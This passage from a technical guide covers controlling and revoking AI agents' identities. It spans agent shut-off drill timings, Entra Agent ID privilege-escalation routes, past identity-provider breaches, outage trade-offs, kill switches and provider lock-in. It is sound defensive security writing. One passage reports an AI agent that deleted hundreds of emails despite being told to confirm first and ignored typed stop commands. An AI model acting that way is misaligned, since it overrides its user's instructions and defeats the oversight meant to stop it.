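| Chat | Vendor acts on a shared signal | 20 seconds | 10 |
| Wiki | Token lookup with a short cache | 4 minutes | 120 |
| Project tracker | Five-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 150 |
| Calendar | One-hour token expires | 52 minutes | 1,560 |
| Customer database | Nightly job after SCIM deactivation | 9 hours | 16,200 |
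| Billing | Nothing, because the agent has an API key | Still working after 26 hours | At least 46,800 |

The median is five minutes, but the slowest application, which holds the billing records, never stopped the agent. The company should report both results to the board, as "median five minutes, slowest more than 26 hours and still open". Shortening the calendar's tokens to five minutes would change neither figure, so the engineer should deal with the billing key first.

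The time a drill starts can change how long the agent keeps its access. In this example, the engineer disabled the agent at 3 p.m. and the customer database ran its job at midnight. If the drill had started just after midnight, the agent could have kept its access for almost 24 hours. It's better to report that longer limit, because an attack can start at any hour.

When a vendor says it acts on shared signals, the engineer should also compare the time the provider sent the event with the time of the agent's last successful call. If the provider sent the event after one second and the agent continued for 52 minutes, the vendor may have received it and still waited for the token to expire. The OpenID Foundation's working group lists a free website for testing transmitters and receivers, which can help show whether the fault lies in delivery or in the vendor's response.

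Acme can't install a test agent inside a product like Drift, but it can disconnect the real integration during a quiet hour, using the vendor's and the application's own controls, and time how long that takes. The person on the night shift should do it, starting from the written instructions, since half the delay may come from finding out who has the administrator's password for Salesforce.

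## Protecting the identity provider from takeover

In its drills, Acme assumes that its own staff control the identity provider. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account there can turn a disabled agent back on, widen its permissions or create a new one. The wiki, the chat application and every other service that trusts the provider will accept the tokens it then issues to the agent, because they are genuine. An intruder who steals the key used to sign tokens can make valid ones without taking over an account.

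### What an intruder gains at each level

In Microsoft Entra, the reach of a break-in depends on what the intruder controls:

| What the intruder controls | Agents | Applications | Customer organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's access token | That agent | The one application named in the token | One |
| A blueprint's credential | Every agent made from the blueprint | Everything those agents can reach | Every organization that uses the blueprint |
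| The Agent ID Administrator role | Every agent made from the company's own blueprints | Everything those agents can reach | The company, plus customers of any blueprint it publishes |
| Global Administrator, Entra's most powerful role | Every agent in the company's tenant | Every application that trusts the tenant | The company, plus customers of any blueprint it publishes |
| The provider's signing key | Any agent the intruder names in a forged token | Every application that accepts the key | Every organization whose tokens the key can sign |

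According to Microsoft, an agent identity can get tokens only in the tenant where it was created, so a token stolen from Acme's agent doesn't work at another company. The token also expires soon, but someone who holds a blueprint's credential can keep requesting new tokens until that credential expires or somebody removes it.

A single agent can still put the whole tenant at risk if an administrator gives it the wrong permission. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes an attempt to assign agents 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass classes as dangerous. One of the six lets an agent assign administrator roles that Entra doesn't allow the agent itself to hold.

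An administrator has to grant any of these six permissions before an agent can use it, so a company can search its agents for them and remove them. The list isn't complete. In July, Datadog Security Labs found that agents could also hold permissions to change the sign-in credentials of any user in the tenant.

### One blueprint and 5,000 agents

In June 2026, Datadog Security Labs reported that whoever controls an Entra blueprint, the template that holds its agents' credentials, controls every agent identity made from it. This includes agents in other customers' tenants. If a software vendor publishes one blueprint, 20 customers use it, and each has the maximum of 250 agents, a single stolen credential opens

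20 × 250 = 5,000 agent identities

Each agent can also have its own user account, which could add another 5,000 accounts. An ordinary Entra application has one identity in each tenant, so the same theft would give access to only 20 identities.

However, the number of identities is a poor measure of harm. An ordinary application with permission to read all mail can expose more data than 250 agents that can each read one calendar. Agents can also have roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Compass found no restrictions on which roles they can have. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) recommends tracing each blueprint through its agents to the cloud resources they can reach. Shamir's company, SpecterOps, sells a tool for this, but a small company could do the tracing in a spreadsheet.

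Most vendors will have far fewer than 250 agents at each customer. If the 20 customers have ten each, the total is 200. But Compass Security found that a blueprint can always create new agents in a customer's tenant, and that these agents can inherit permissions the customer has already approved for the blueprint. An intruder could therefore create an eleventh agent with the same permissions, even after the customer disabled the first ten. The inherited permissions don't appear on the agent's own record, so a reviewer also has to check the blueprint and its account in the tenant.

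A customer can't directly inspect the credential of a vendor's blueprint, but according to Datadog Security Labs, the customer's sign-in logs show what type of credential the blueprint used. The customer can use them to spot a vendor that still signs in with a plain secret, but not to find a second secret that an intruder has added and hasn't used yet. The customer may not know that it needs to shut off the vendor's agents unless the vendor warns it.

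Datadog suggests asking whether the customer can create its own copy of the blueprint, which would put the credential under the customer's control. A vendor could also make a separate blueprint for each customer. One stolen credential would then expose at most 250 agents instead of 5,000, as long as the vendor didn't store all 20 credentials in the same place.

### An administrator role that reached too far

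Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role so that staff could manage agents without controlling other software. In February 2026, the identity security company Silverfort found that someone with only this role could take over software identities unrelated to agents.

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* traces the problem to the way Microsoft built agent identities. They are a special type of service principal, the account Entra gives to a program. Silverfort thinks Entra's check on who could change an agent's owner didn't properly separate agents from other service principals. Anyone who took over a program's account by changing its owner got all of its permissions. If a company's backup software had Global Administrator rights, an employee whose job was to manage AI agents could have acquired those rights too.

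Silverfort reported the flaw to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and finished rolling out a repair to all its clouds by 9 April. On 28 April, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, published a warning, *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation and Tenant Takeover* (2026), which advised organizations to search their logs for suspicious changes of ownership and new secrets. The search is still worth doing because the repair blocks new takeovers but doesn't remove credentials added before it.

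Few companies had assigned the role at the time, so the flaw may have done little damage, but it could have become serious as agents spread. About 99% of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one service principal with powerful permissions. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those tenants had more than 100 of them. Entra's administration page also did not mark the role as privileged, which may have led some administrators to assign it too freely.

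The role is still powerful after the repair. In Compass's tests, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could add credentials to a blueprint, as its owners can. Cloud Application Administrators couldn't control agents in those tests, but Microsoft lists that role among those that can manage agent identities. Until a company has tested this in its own tenant, it should count Cloud Application Administrators among the people who could take over an agent.

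### The forged Microsoft tokens of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read mail at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in 503 related personal accounts. They forged tokens using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that a second flaw made Microsoft's business mail service accept the consumer key. The hackers could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, no matter how strong a customer's passwords or how strict its sign-in rules.

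Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The Board concluded that the break-in was preventable. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

The repair was much simpler than it would have been if the hackers had stolen thousands of passwords. The State Department noticed unusual activity on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. By 27 June, Microsoft had revoked the key and cleared stored data that depended on it. The hackers almost immediately switched to phishing, which suggests they had lost access everywhere at once. Microsoft had stopped signing tokens with the old key, so any token signed with it identified a victim.

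### Okta's support system

Okta's 2023 breach began in its customer support system, where customers upload files to help Okta diagnose problems. Some of these files contained session tokens, which let anyone who holds them continue a session someone else signed in to. Bradbury (2023) reports in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access to files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October. The intruder used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them.

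Okta's central position made this worse, because one support system contained tokens from many companies. The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September and BeyondTrust did so on 2 October, but Okta missed the downloads in its logs for 14 days. It had searched for files that people opened from a support case, but the intruder had opened them from a different page, which recorded another type of event. BeyondTrust supplied the network address that led Okta to the right records.

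Okta found the downloads on 17 October and that day disabled the account the intruder was using and revoked the session tokens in the stolen files. Two days later, it found further downloads in delayed logs and revoked more tokens. Okta could do this itself, without asking each of the 134 customers to find and cancel its own tokens.

It could not take back the other information in the files. In late November, Bradbury added in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the intruder had downloaded a report containing names and email addresses, which could help someone write convincing phishing messages.

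### Midnight Blizzard

Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 19 January that hackers working for Russia had read the email of some of its senior leaders and its cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The break-in began in late November 2023, when the hackers guessed the password to an old test account.

According to Microsoft, the account had no second sign-in check, and it gave the hackers access to a forgotten test application with high-level access to the company's main systems. They used that application to give other applications permission to read mailboxes. Central control made this worse because a single permission granted in the directory could open mailboxes across the company. The hackers read a very small percentage of those mailboxes.

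Central records also helped Microsoft find the intruders. Its investigators identified the attack from logs of programs reading mail, and they could search a single directory for the applications responsible. Secrets that people had sent by email were harder to deal with. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen messages to reach some of its source code and internal systems. Customers had shared some of the secrets with Microsoft, which had to contact those customers as it found the secrets in the stolen messages.

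### The Entra flaw of 2025

*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a flaw that could have given an intruder control of almost any Entra tenant. Microsoft's services used special tokens to act for users when communicating with each other. An old directory service failed to check which customer a token came from, so a token issued in a test tenant also worked in other companies' tenants.

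The design of these tokens made the flaw especially dangerous. They lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and conditional access didn't apply to them. Entra kept no record of issuing them, and the old service didn't log what people read through it. Changes made through the service were usually logged, but under the name of the administrator the intruder had impersonated.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later, restricted the tokens further on 6 August, and said in a notice on 4 September that customers didn't need to do anything. Mollema published the details on 17 September. If every customer had run its own copy of the faulty software, some would probably still be using it. But SecurityWeek warns that such a reassuring notice can hide how serious a flaw was.

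Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers can search for suspicious changes, but they can't confirm for themselves that nobody read their directories. Mollema thinks Microsoft's separate clouds for particular countries were probably safe from an attack that started in the main one, because they use their own signing keys.

### Defences and what each one stops

| Defence | What it stops | What can get past it |
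|---|---|---|
| Credentials without stored secrets | Theft of a password from code, email or a configuration file | An intruder inside the agent's own environment |
| Few blueprint owners | Takeover through an ordinary developer's account | Takeover through an administrator's account |
| Separate blueprints for separate risks | Spread from one group of agents to another | An intruder who finds both credentials in one place |
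| Keys in protected hardware | Copying the key | Someone who can make the hardware sign for them |
| Two-person approval | A dangerous change by one stolen account | Any route that doesn't require approval |
| Logs outside the provider | Destruction of evidence by an intruder | Events that the provider never recorded |

Owners are easy to overlook because Entra adds them automatically. Microsoft says that an employee who creates a blueprint with the Agent ID Developer role becomes its owner. Red Canary notes that an intruder who compromises an owner's account can act as the blueprint's agents, whatever other roles the owner has. When an agent goes into production, a company could remove the developer and leave two people from a central team as owners. The business manager can be a sponsor instead, since sponsors couldn't change credentials in Compass's tests. Semperis recommends looking for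 owners whose accounts are disabled, because an agent can appear to have somebody in charge after that person has left.

Two-person approval has to cover these owners too. In its best practices for Agent ID, Microsoft suggests that an identity administrator check each agent's settings before it goes into production. That check can catch a mistake at launch but not a credential added six months later. A company can require a second person's approval before anyone uses an administrator role, but a blueprint owner can add a credential without such a role. It is safer to make all changes through a deployment system that requires a reviewer, and to raise an alert when a blueprint gets a new credential any other way. To test the alert, an owner can add a spare credential to a test blueprint without telling the security team and time how long the team takes to notice.

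If a blueprint uses a certificate, Microsoft recommends keeping its private key in a vault or a hardware security module (a device that signs data without releasing the key) and replacing the certificate at least once a year. Customers depend on the provider to protect the key that signs everyone's tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that providers keep such keys in isolated storage, replace them automatically and often, for example every month, and use separate keys for individual customers where possible. Monthly replacement would have made a key from 2016 useless long before 2023, and separate keys would have limited the damage from one stolen key to one customer.

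The Board also praises Google for recording each token it issues and checking that record when somebody presents the token. A forged token fails this check even if its signature is valid. But the Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. Acme's wiki and chat application would still have to trust the signature, so customers should ask how the provider protects its signing keys, even if the provider's own services check the record.

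Acme could still detect some forgeries afterward. If the chat application and the provider both log each token's unique number, an engineer can look for tokens that the application accepted but the provider has no record of issuing. This works only if Acme keeps copies of both logs where the provider's administrators can't delete them.

Copies of logs have to exist before an incident. The State Department detected the break-in with an alert its staff wrote and a mail log that Microsoft offered only in a premium license. The Commerce Department didn't have that license. Microsoft switched the log on after the break-in but couldn't supply the earlier entries. The Board wants cloud providers to keep access logs for at least six months at no extra charge. It recommends keeping access logs for signing keys as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

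Companies shouldn't count on the provider's automatic warnings. In July, Datadog Security Labs quoted a Microsoft page saying that all risk detections for agents were "offline". A conditional access rule that blocks high-risk agents does nothing if Entra never rates an agent as high-risk, so a company should check that detection is working before relying on the rule.

### Are scattered credentials safer?

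The usual argument for trusting one provider despite these failures is that scattered passwords and API keys are harder for companies to find, and intruders steal them more often. Some of the provider breaches support this. The intruder at Okta used a service account's password that had been saved in an employee's personal Google account, and Midnight Blizzard got further into Microsoft with secrets from old emails.

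Suppliers that hold tokens for many customers are targets too. On 11 June 2026, ten months after the Drift thefts, an intruder broke into Klue, a market research platform that hundreds of large companies use. According to Datadog Security Labs, the intruder took tokens for customers' accounts at Salesforce and the sales software company Gong. Klue had gathered separate customers' credentials in one place. A company that avoids a central identity provider can therefore still depend on central stores of credentials that it doesn't control.

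A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an agent system uses 200 applications with a separate key for each. Every key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the company takes 180 days to notice a theft and replace the key. On average, it has

200 × 0.01 × 180 = 360 application-days of exposure a year

Now suppose all 200 applications rely on one provider, which has a 0.5% chance of a complete takeover in a year and needs 30 days to recover. The average is

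0.005 × 200 × 30 = 30 application-days a year

With these invented numbers, the provider is 12 times safer on average, and it would remain safer until its yearly chance of a takeover reached 6%. But the average doesn't show how bad a single takeover would be. The theft of one key causes 180 application-days of harm, while a takeover of the provider causes 6,000, and many other companies may need help in the same week. A takeover might therefore ruin a business that could survive several small thefts.

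Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to replace these guesses. Sophos found weak management of non-human identities behind 41% of identity breaches, but that doesn't say how often a typical key gets stolen. Scattered keys could account for most breaches just because there are so many of them. A fair comparison would need:

- the number of credentials of each kind at similar companies, and how many were stolen in a year;
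- the time from theft to detection, and from detection to repair;
- the applications and customer records that each theft exposed;
- all the customers that a provider's failure put at risk, as well as those whose data the intruder took.

Insurers and companies that investigate breaches probably have some of this information. They could track businesses that moved applications to a provider at different times, and compare thefts before and after each move. That would be fairer than comparing businesses that use a provider with those that don't, since the first group may have better security teams. Takeovers of a provider are so rare that researchers would have to combine many years of records from several providers. They would also have to decide how to count a flaw like the one Mollema found, which put nearly every customer at risk but apparently harmed no one.

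For most companies, an identity provider is probably a better choice than separate API keys, because they are unlikely to track hundreds of keys well and can't respond to a theft they haven't noticed. The case for the provider is weaker if a company has only a few agents, each with one narrow key that somebody replaces every week. Such a company might reasonably keep its most sensitive system, such as payroll, under separate credentials so that someone who takes over the provider can't reach it. For everything else, it should delete an agent's old API key as soon as access through the provider works, since an agent with both can be compromised through either.

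## Planning for dependence on one provider

Once a company has deleted its agents' old API keys, the agents can reach its applications only through the identity provider. This makes the provider a control point, but it also means the agents stop working if the provider's service stops, whether because of a technical fault, a contract dispute or government sanctions.

### Token lifetimes in an outage

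Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent keeps its access after somebody disables it. During an identity provider outage, agents that are still authorized also lose access when their tokens expire, because they can't renew them.

Suppose a provider goes down for 60 minutes, and the applications check tokens without contacting it. If the agents use five-minute tokens, all of them lose access within five minutes, so each one stops for at least 55 minutes. If they use 24-hour tokens of random ages, only the agents with less than an hour left on their tokens lose access, which is about 4% of them (60 of 1,440 minutes).

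For an outage of length *H* and a token lifetime *L*, the share of agents that lose access is *H*/*L*, or all of them if *H* is longer than *L*. The average time without access, counting every agent, is

*H*²/(2*L*) if *H* ≤ *L*, and *H* − *L*/2 if *H* > *L*

| Token lifetime | Agents that lose access in a 60-minute outage | Average time without access | Longest access after someone disables an agent |
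|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 57.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 24 hours | 4% | 1.25 minutes | 24 hours |

Agents can improve this trade-off by renewing their tokens early. If an agent replaces its *L*-minute token every *r* minutes, it always has at least *L* − *r* minutes left, so it can survive an outage of *H* minutes if *L* is at least *H* + *r*. An agent that renews every five minutes needs a 65-minute token to get through an hour-long outage. After a shut-off, it could continue for up to 65 minutes, much worse than five minutes but far better than 24 hours. It would also send the provider as many requests as an agent with five-minute tokens.

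A longer token lifetime doesn't help an application that looks up every token with the provider, because those lookups fail as soon as the provider goes down. An agent may also depend on several services at once. With ID-JAG, it needs the provider, the other company's authorization server and perhaps a gateway. If each of the three works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are up 99.7% of the time. The agent then faces about two hours of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes if it depended on one service.

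The end of an outage can also cause trouble. If 500 agents request new tokens in the same second, they may overload the provider again, so each should wait a random time first. When an agent then works through an hour's backlog, a system that monitors for sudden bursts of activity may flag it as an attacker.

### What recent outages affected

Microsoft reported 99.999% availability for Entra in April 2025, just after it began counting sign-ins that succeed on a retry through its backup authentication system. The old method would have given 99.998%. Failures don't come evenly, so although 0.001% of a month is only 26 seconds, a customer can go months without a problem and then lose most of a working day.

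Entra had an outage of several hours on 29 October 2025. Virtualization Review (2026) traces it to Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic, even though Microsoft had spent years adding backups for the services that Entra depends on. StatusGator's *Microsoft Entra Outage History* lists an outage of 8 hours and 45 minutes, possibly the same one, in which administrators had trouble using Entra's functions. An administrator who can't use those functions can't disable an agent through Entra.

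Backups are less useful when somebody makes a wrong change. In February 2025, Microsoft accidentally removed the internet address records for one of Entra's sign-in methods. According to its *Post Incident Review (PIR)*, the failures began gradually, as stored copies of the addresses expired over five minutes. Microsoft had resolved about 94% of the impact within two hours.

Agents can also lose the service that proves their identity. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a nearly five-hour failure on 2 and 3 February 2026 that affected virtual machines and managed identities in several regions. Microsoft recommends managed identities as the credential for agent blueprints, so a company that followed this advice could find its agents unable to start or get tokens even while Entra was working.

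An identity provider outage can affect other vendors' products. When Entra sign-ins failed at the University of Northern Iowa on 23 February 2026, UNI's *Resolved* (2026) listed Atlassian's Confluence among the affected services.

Okta divides its customers among separate copies of its service, called cells. On 26 December 2025, one US cell had errors and slow responses for more than two hours because of a failure at Okta's cloud supplier, according to a notice copied in Pingoru's *Okta incident*. Administrators saw a banner saying that the cell was in read-only mode. A complete outage eventually stops every agent, but in read-only mode an agent may still be able to get tokens while administrators presumably can't disable it.

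### What may continue, and how to stop it

While the provider is unreachable, a gateway or application can refuse expired tokens or accept them for a while longer. Refusing is the right default, but if an agent only reads public help articles, an extra hour of access does little harm and may keep a support team working.

An attacker who can block the gateway's connection to the provider also gets the extra hour, so a company should decide which actions to allow during that hour. It might allow reading but not refunds, set a fixed end time, and exclude any agent that the provider had already disabled when the gateway last checked. Microsoft offers a similar choice for employees. Its backup system can extend their existing sessions during an Entra outage, and administrators can turn this off in individual conditional access policies. A customer should ask Microsoft whether the backup system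 covers agent identities before relying on it for agents.

The company also needs a way to stop an agent without the provider. Okta's Runtime Kill Switch acts at the gateway, but it starts when somebody deactivates the agent in Okta, so it may not work while Okta is in read-only mode. A gateway that keeps its own list of blocked agents avoids this problem. The hosting platform team can also stop the agent's process, and the network team can cut the agent's connection.

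*Re* (astral100, 2026), addressed to NIST, describes an AI agent that deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment, who had told it to confirm before acting. The agent ignored typed commands to stop, and the director had to disconnect the hardware. A company can't rely on someone being close enough to the right machine to do that. To test whether it can stop an agent without its provider, it should block the gateway's connection to the provider and ask the night-shift analyst to stop a test agent.

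### Emergency accounts

Administrators need a way in when normal sign-in fails. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with permanent Global Administrator rights, protected by strong sign-in methods that don't depend on the usual ones. These accounts help if a badly written conditional access rule locks everyone out, or if a company's own sign-in system fails.

Temporary administrator roles are safer in ordinary use, but in Entra they depend on Privileged Identity Management. A configuration change caused failures in that service in December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)*. During such a failure, an analyst who normally activates the Conditional Access Administrator role before blocking agents might be unable to activate it. Emergency accounts should therefore hold their rights permanently.

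An emergency account inside Entra won't help if Entra is down. A company needs a few local accounts on the hosting platform, the gateway and the most sensitive applications, and these must work without the provider. The inventory was meant to find and remove accounts like these, so someone has to record them, raise an alert each time anyone uses one, and make sure no agent can read their passwords.

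It's easy to accidentally make an emergency plan depend on the provider that has failed. The emergency password may be in a vault that opens only through Entra, and the instructions may be on a wiki that also uses Entra. Staff will find these dependencies quickly in a drill where nobody may use the provider.

### A standby provider

A standby provider could issue tokens while the main one is down, but only if the applications already trust it and each agent has an identity and permissions there. If someone disables an agent at the main provider and nobody updates the standby, the agent can still get new tokens from the standby. The standby also gives attackers a second target.

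The two providers may not fail independently either. On 24 July 2026, customers on four Okta cells had timeouts and couldn't log in for half an hour. Okta attributed this to a third party, according to a notice reproduced by Pingoru. That same hour, Auth0's *Regional Service Disruption on Public Cloud Environments* (2026) reported problems in two US environments. Okta owns Auth0. The notices don't establish a common cause, but a customer using one provider as a backup for the other could have lost both.

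For most agents, a standby identity provider is more trouble than an hour's delay. It may be worthwhile for a few, such as an agent that checks payments for fraud, as long as the standby runs on a different cloud from the main provider and one procedure disables the agent at both.

### Licenses and conflicts of interest

There is no reliable public count of how many AI agents each identity provider controls. Figures for the wider identity market wouldn't show this, because a company can use one provider for employees and another for agents. Looking at what a customer has to buy and which products work together is more useful. In late August, for example, Okta was still the only provider that worked with Claude's managed MCP connections.

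Microsoft charges extra for some of its most important controls. Microsoft lists these ways to get conditional access for agents:

- Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that includes Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents.
- Agent 365 with either Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3.
- Agent 365 with either Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5, if the rules use an agent's risk rating.

A company that already pays for conditional access for its employees needs another license to apply the rules to agents. *Licensing Conditional Access*, an entry in Entra Diff's log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the documentation described this requirement as "starting soon" until August 2026, when Microsoft changed it to current. A customer could have designed its controls during the preview and then had to pay more to keep using them. Buyers should ask in writing what happens to a blocking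 rule if the license lapses, since Entra allows agents' token requests when no rule blocks them.

A bundle can be a good deal for a company that wants everything in it. But a customer with E7 has already paid for Microsoft's agent controls, so a rival product has to be good enough to justify the extra cost.

Microsoft controls access for other companies' agents and also sells its own. Its limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint applies to some outside platforms but not to Microsoft's. The difference may exist because Microsoft can more easily stop its own platforms from creating agents by mistake, but it still gives customers who outgrow the limit a reason to move to Microsoft's agents.

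Amazon, Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow have a similar conflict when they offer both agents and tools to manage them. A customer can check for unequal treatment by registering one agent from the provider's own platform and one from a rival's, then comparing the licenses the agents need, the limits on them, the detail in their logs and the time it takes to shut each one off.

### Okta's claim to neutrality

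Okta doesn't depend on selling a rival agent platform, and it presents this as an advantage. In May, Okta (2026) announced that its product for AI agents worked alongside other identity providers, including Entra and Ping. Employees keep signing in through their existing provider. When an employee uses an agent, Okta checks that provider's signed statement about the employee, then applies its own rules to the agent.

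Using Entra for employee sign-in and Okta for agent tokens lets a company buy agent controls without replacing its whole sign-in system. It doesn't provide a backup, because an agent acting for an employee needs both providers. The employee can't sign in if Entra is down, and the agent can't get a new token if Okta is down.

On 10 November, Okta went further by letting companies keep the identities of both employees and agents in another provider that supports Cross App Access, according to クラウド Watch's Japanese news report *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). The report names Ping, Descope and Oracle as examples.

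A company that uses Okta to connect agents from five platforms can replace any of those platforms more easily. But its list of owners, its access rules and its stored application secrets may then all be in Okta, which would make Okta harder to replace. Okta's argument that the tools built into agent platforms create lock-in and that its own product avoids it is therefore only partly true.

### The Blueprint Alliance

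In September 2026, Okta announced the Blueprint Alliance, a group of companies that plan to develop a shared design for securing agents. THE Journal's *New Industry Alliance to Work Toward Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) lists 12 founding members. Besides Okta, they are cloud companies (AWS and Google Cloud), security companies (CrowdStrike, Proofpoint, Wiz and Zscaler), makers of business software (Salesforce and ServiceNow), and companies with tools for developers and data teams (Databricks, Docker and Lovable). Two customers, GE Appliances and World Central Kitchen, act as advisers. The list doesn't include Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI or any large identity provider that competes directly with Okta for employee sign-ins, such as Ping.

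The Blueprint Alliance wants security controls and risk signals to work across its members' products, according to *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* (Gayton, 2026). Its design covers finding agents, limiting their access, monitoring them and responding to incidents, for example by revoking tokens. The design expands an earlier Okta framework and uses existing open standards. Members also plan to test their products together.

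The reference design would address a real weakness, since a stop signal is useful only if other vendors act on it. Salesforce's membership is encouraging because attackers took so much data from its customers through Drift. However, the design is only advice, and it doesn't oblige Salesforce to cancel an agent's tokens within a minute of a signal from Okta, or Okta to help a customer move its agents elsewhere. Published test results with revocation times for each pair of products would be much better evidence that vendors act on stop signals.

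Microsoft belongs to a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has 37 initial partners. CrowdStrike, Databricks, Salesforce and ServiceNow belong to both. The group calls for security that works across vendors and avoids a single point of failure, but as of August it had not announced a reference design or a release schedule, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). A customer that uses Entra with Okta's agent controls would benefit most if the two groups tested their products together.

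### When a provider stops serving a customer

An outage usually ends within a day, but a provider that suspends a customer on purpose may not restore the service for weeks, if ever.

The best-known recent case involves Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States sanctioned in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

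These accounts agree that Khan lost access. They don't establish who made the decision or who switched off the account, and it would be wrong to say that Microsoft cut off the whole court. The court still drew a lesson about dependence. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

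Sanctions have also led to a whole company losing access. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara a few days later. Reuters reported that Nayara, which said it had paid for its licenses, went to court in Delhi and that Microsoft then restored the services. India had not adopted the European sanctions, so the case shows that a company can lose access because of rules made outside its own country.

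A provider can also restrict a customer's access to enforce its own terms of service. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft didn't need a court order to disable the services, though many people will think the decision was right.

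None of these disputes concerned agent identities, but the same kind of action would affect them. If a provider disables one person's account, agents can no longer get tokens to act for that person, but agents that use their own identities keep working. If it suspends the whole organization's account, every agent loses access as its tokens expire, and administrators may lose the records they need to set the agents up elsewhere.

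In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The commitment is useful, but a lawsuit doesn't necessarily keep agents running while the judges decide. Okta is also an American company, so switching to it from Microsoft's Entra does little to reduce exposure to US sanctions.

The risk is remote for most businesses, and they can deal with much of it in the contract. They should ask for notice before a suspension, a period of read-only access to logs and records, and a right to export them. Sanctions law may override these terms, so a company with a realistic chance of being targeted also needs to keep its own recent copies of those logs and records.

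### Alternatives to a single provider

| Arrangement | How to stop an agent | Main costs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commercial provider | Disable it in one place, then wait for applications to respond | Licenses and difficulty leaving | The provider |
| Several federated providers | Disable every identity that the agent has | More licenses, setup and testing | Each provider, for the access it handles |
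| A provider the company runs itself | Disable it on the company's own system | Engineers, security and night cover | The company and its hosting supplier |
| Portable credentials | Mark the credential as revoked and wait for applications to notice | New software in agents and applications | The issuer, and each application that decides whom to trust |

With several federated providers, applications accept signed statements from more than one issuer. A company could use Okta for its support agents and Entra for its finance agents, so that if one provider failed, the agents using the other would keep working. This helps only if the two groups don't depend on each other. If every finance job calls a support agent, finance jobs need both providers to be working.

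Running an open-source provider such as Keycloak gives a company the most direct control, including over updates and signing keys, although Microsoft can still switch off the machines if the company hosts the system on Azure. Someone also has to be ready to repair it at any hour. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. Even then, most companies would probably have more outages than Microsoft does.

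Supporters of decentralized identity propose a larger change, in which the agent brings its own proof of identity and permission. The agent gets a decentralized identifier (DID), which points to a document listing its public keys. The company using the agent signs a credential stating, for example, that the agent may read certain invoices. The agent stores the credential in a digital wallet and presents it to the billing application, along with proof that it holds the matching private key. The application checks the company's signature without asking a central identity provider for a token.

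SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST, recommends this approach for agents that work across many organizations. SpruceID, which sells software for such credentials, wants the company that owns the agents to manage their keys and give each agent a lasting identity but only temporary permissions.

The employer can revoke credentials with a status list, a signed file with an entry for each credential. Each credential contains its position in the list. To revoke one, the employer changes its entry from 0 to 1, and the application gets the change when it next downloads the file. The employer doesn't learn which credential the application is checking, because the application downloads the whole list.

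If the application downloads a new revocation list every 15 minutes, a revoked agent can keep its access for up to 15 minutes. If the application can't get a new list, it must either refuse agents that are still valid or trust an outdated list. Decentralized identity therefore has the same trade-off as token lifetimes. However, it makes outages easier to handle, because any web server can host a copy of a signed list, while only an authorization server can issue a new token.

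Astral100's comment to NIST argues for a "right to exit". Its stated primary author is Astral, an AI agent on the network behind Bluesky. More than 40 agents there have decentralized identifiers (DIDs), and according to astral100, an agent can move to another host and keep its identifier, name and data. This shows that portable identity works in public social media, where an agent mainly needs others to recognize its posts. A billing system has to recognize the agent and also decide whether to let it issue refunds.

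Portable identity can also depend on central services. Bluesky's network mostly uses a type of DID that relies on a shared directory. Applications also need some way to decide which issuers to trust, and SpruceID suggests trust registries for this. If most applications used the same registry, whoever ran it could exclude a company's agents much as an identity provider can.

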